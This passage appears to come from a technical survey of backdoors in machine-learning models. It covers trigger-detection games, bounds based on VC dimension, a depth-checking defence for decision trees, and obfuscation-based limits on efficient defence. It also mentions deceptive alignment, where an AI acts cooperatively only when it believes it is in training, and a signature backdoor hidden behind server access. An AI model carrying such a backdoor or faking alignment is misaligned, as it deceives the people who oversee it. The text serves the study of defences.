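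| Random first layer (2026) | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Nothing for undetectability, lattice problems for strength | Unlimited, sees everything |
| Sparse secrets (2026) | Pretrained image classifiers | Sparse PCA | Efficient, sees all weights |

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Even if nobody can tell that a model has a backdoor, it may be possible to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task for functions with two possible answers. Their game has four steps:

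1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a function f from a class F.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger x*.
3. The attacker picks a function f* in F that disagrees with f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The attacker can't choose the trigger, because otherwise they could swap the roles of f and f*, and nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one. Khaddaj and colleagues described a similar ambiguity using the example of cats in hats.

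This definition has no T, no victim class and no limit on size. The trigger is a single input, as in the sample-targeted attacks described earlier.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with probability

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(V·ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and V is the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane into two sides, V is 3. If V is 1,000 and the attacker changes the answer on one input in a million, V·ε is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If the attacker changes one in a thousand, V·ε is 1 and the theorem may promise nothing better than guessing.

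The defender uses the suspicious function to label small random samples, trains a new function on each sample, and runs the new functions on the suspicious input. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, so it probably includes none of the altered ones. If most of the new functions give a different output than the suspicious function, the input is probably the trigger.

This procedure can take exponential time, but an efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from examples. The converse is false in general. Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function.

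For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence is much faster than learning. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives the answer at the leaf it reaches. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep. An attacker who may change the tree's answers on only very few inputs needs such a deep leaf in either the original or the altered tree, so the defender checks how deep the given input goes.

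If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for Boolean circuits of polynomial size. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that no efficient algorithm can determine which of two equivalent programs the result came from. Neural networks can compute any Boolean circuit, so there seems to be no efficient defence that works for all neural networks.

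### Do real attacks meet these conditions?

Choudhary and colleagues write that the models in the 2022 white-box theorems "bear little resemblance" to the deep networks people use, and that researchers who build practical attacks have not adopted the method. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves call the method a proof of concept. Practical training usually then adjusts the random first layer, and they leave open whether the backdoor would survive that. They also doubt that data poisoning can be white-box undetectable, because it tends to leave statistical traces. The scanners that did well in TrojAI faced attacks with no guarantee of undetectability, so their results don't conflict with the theorems.

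Obfuscation could in principle hide backdoors in arbitrary networks, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider the existing construction far from practical. Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, though a trained network may be hard to understand for less formal reasons. They are partly interested in deceptive alignment, where an AI system behaves cooperatively only when it sees signs that it is in training. No attacker inserts a random trigger in that case, so their positive results may not carry over. But the defender may have the whole training history, which could reveal what can't be found by inspecting the weights alone.

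The objection is weaker against the signature backdoor, which works with any sufficiently large input and which Ngo and colleagues have built for current image classifiers. Anyone who inspects the network may find the signature check, but many users never see the weights because they access the model through a company's server.
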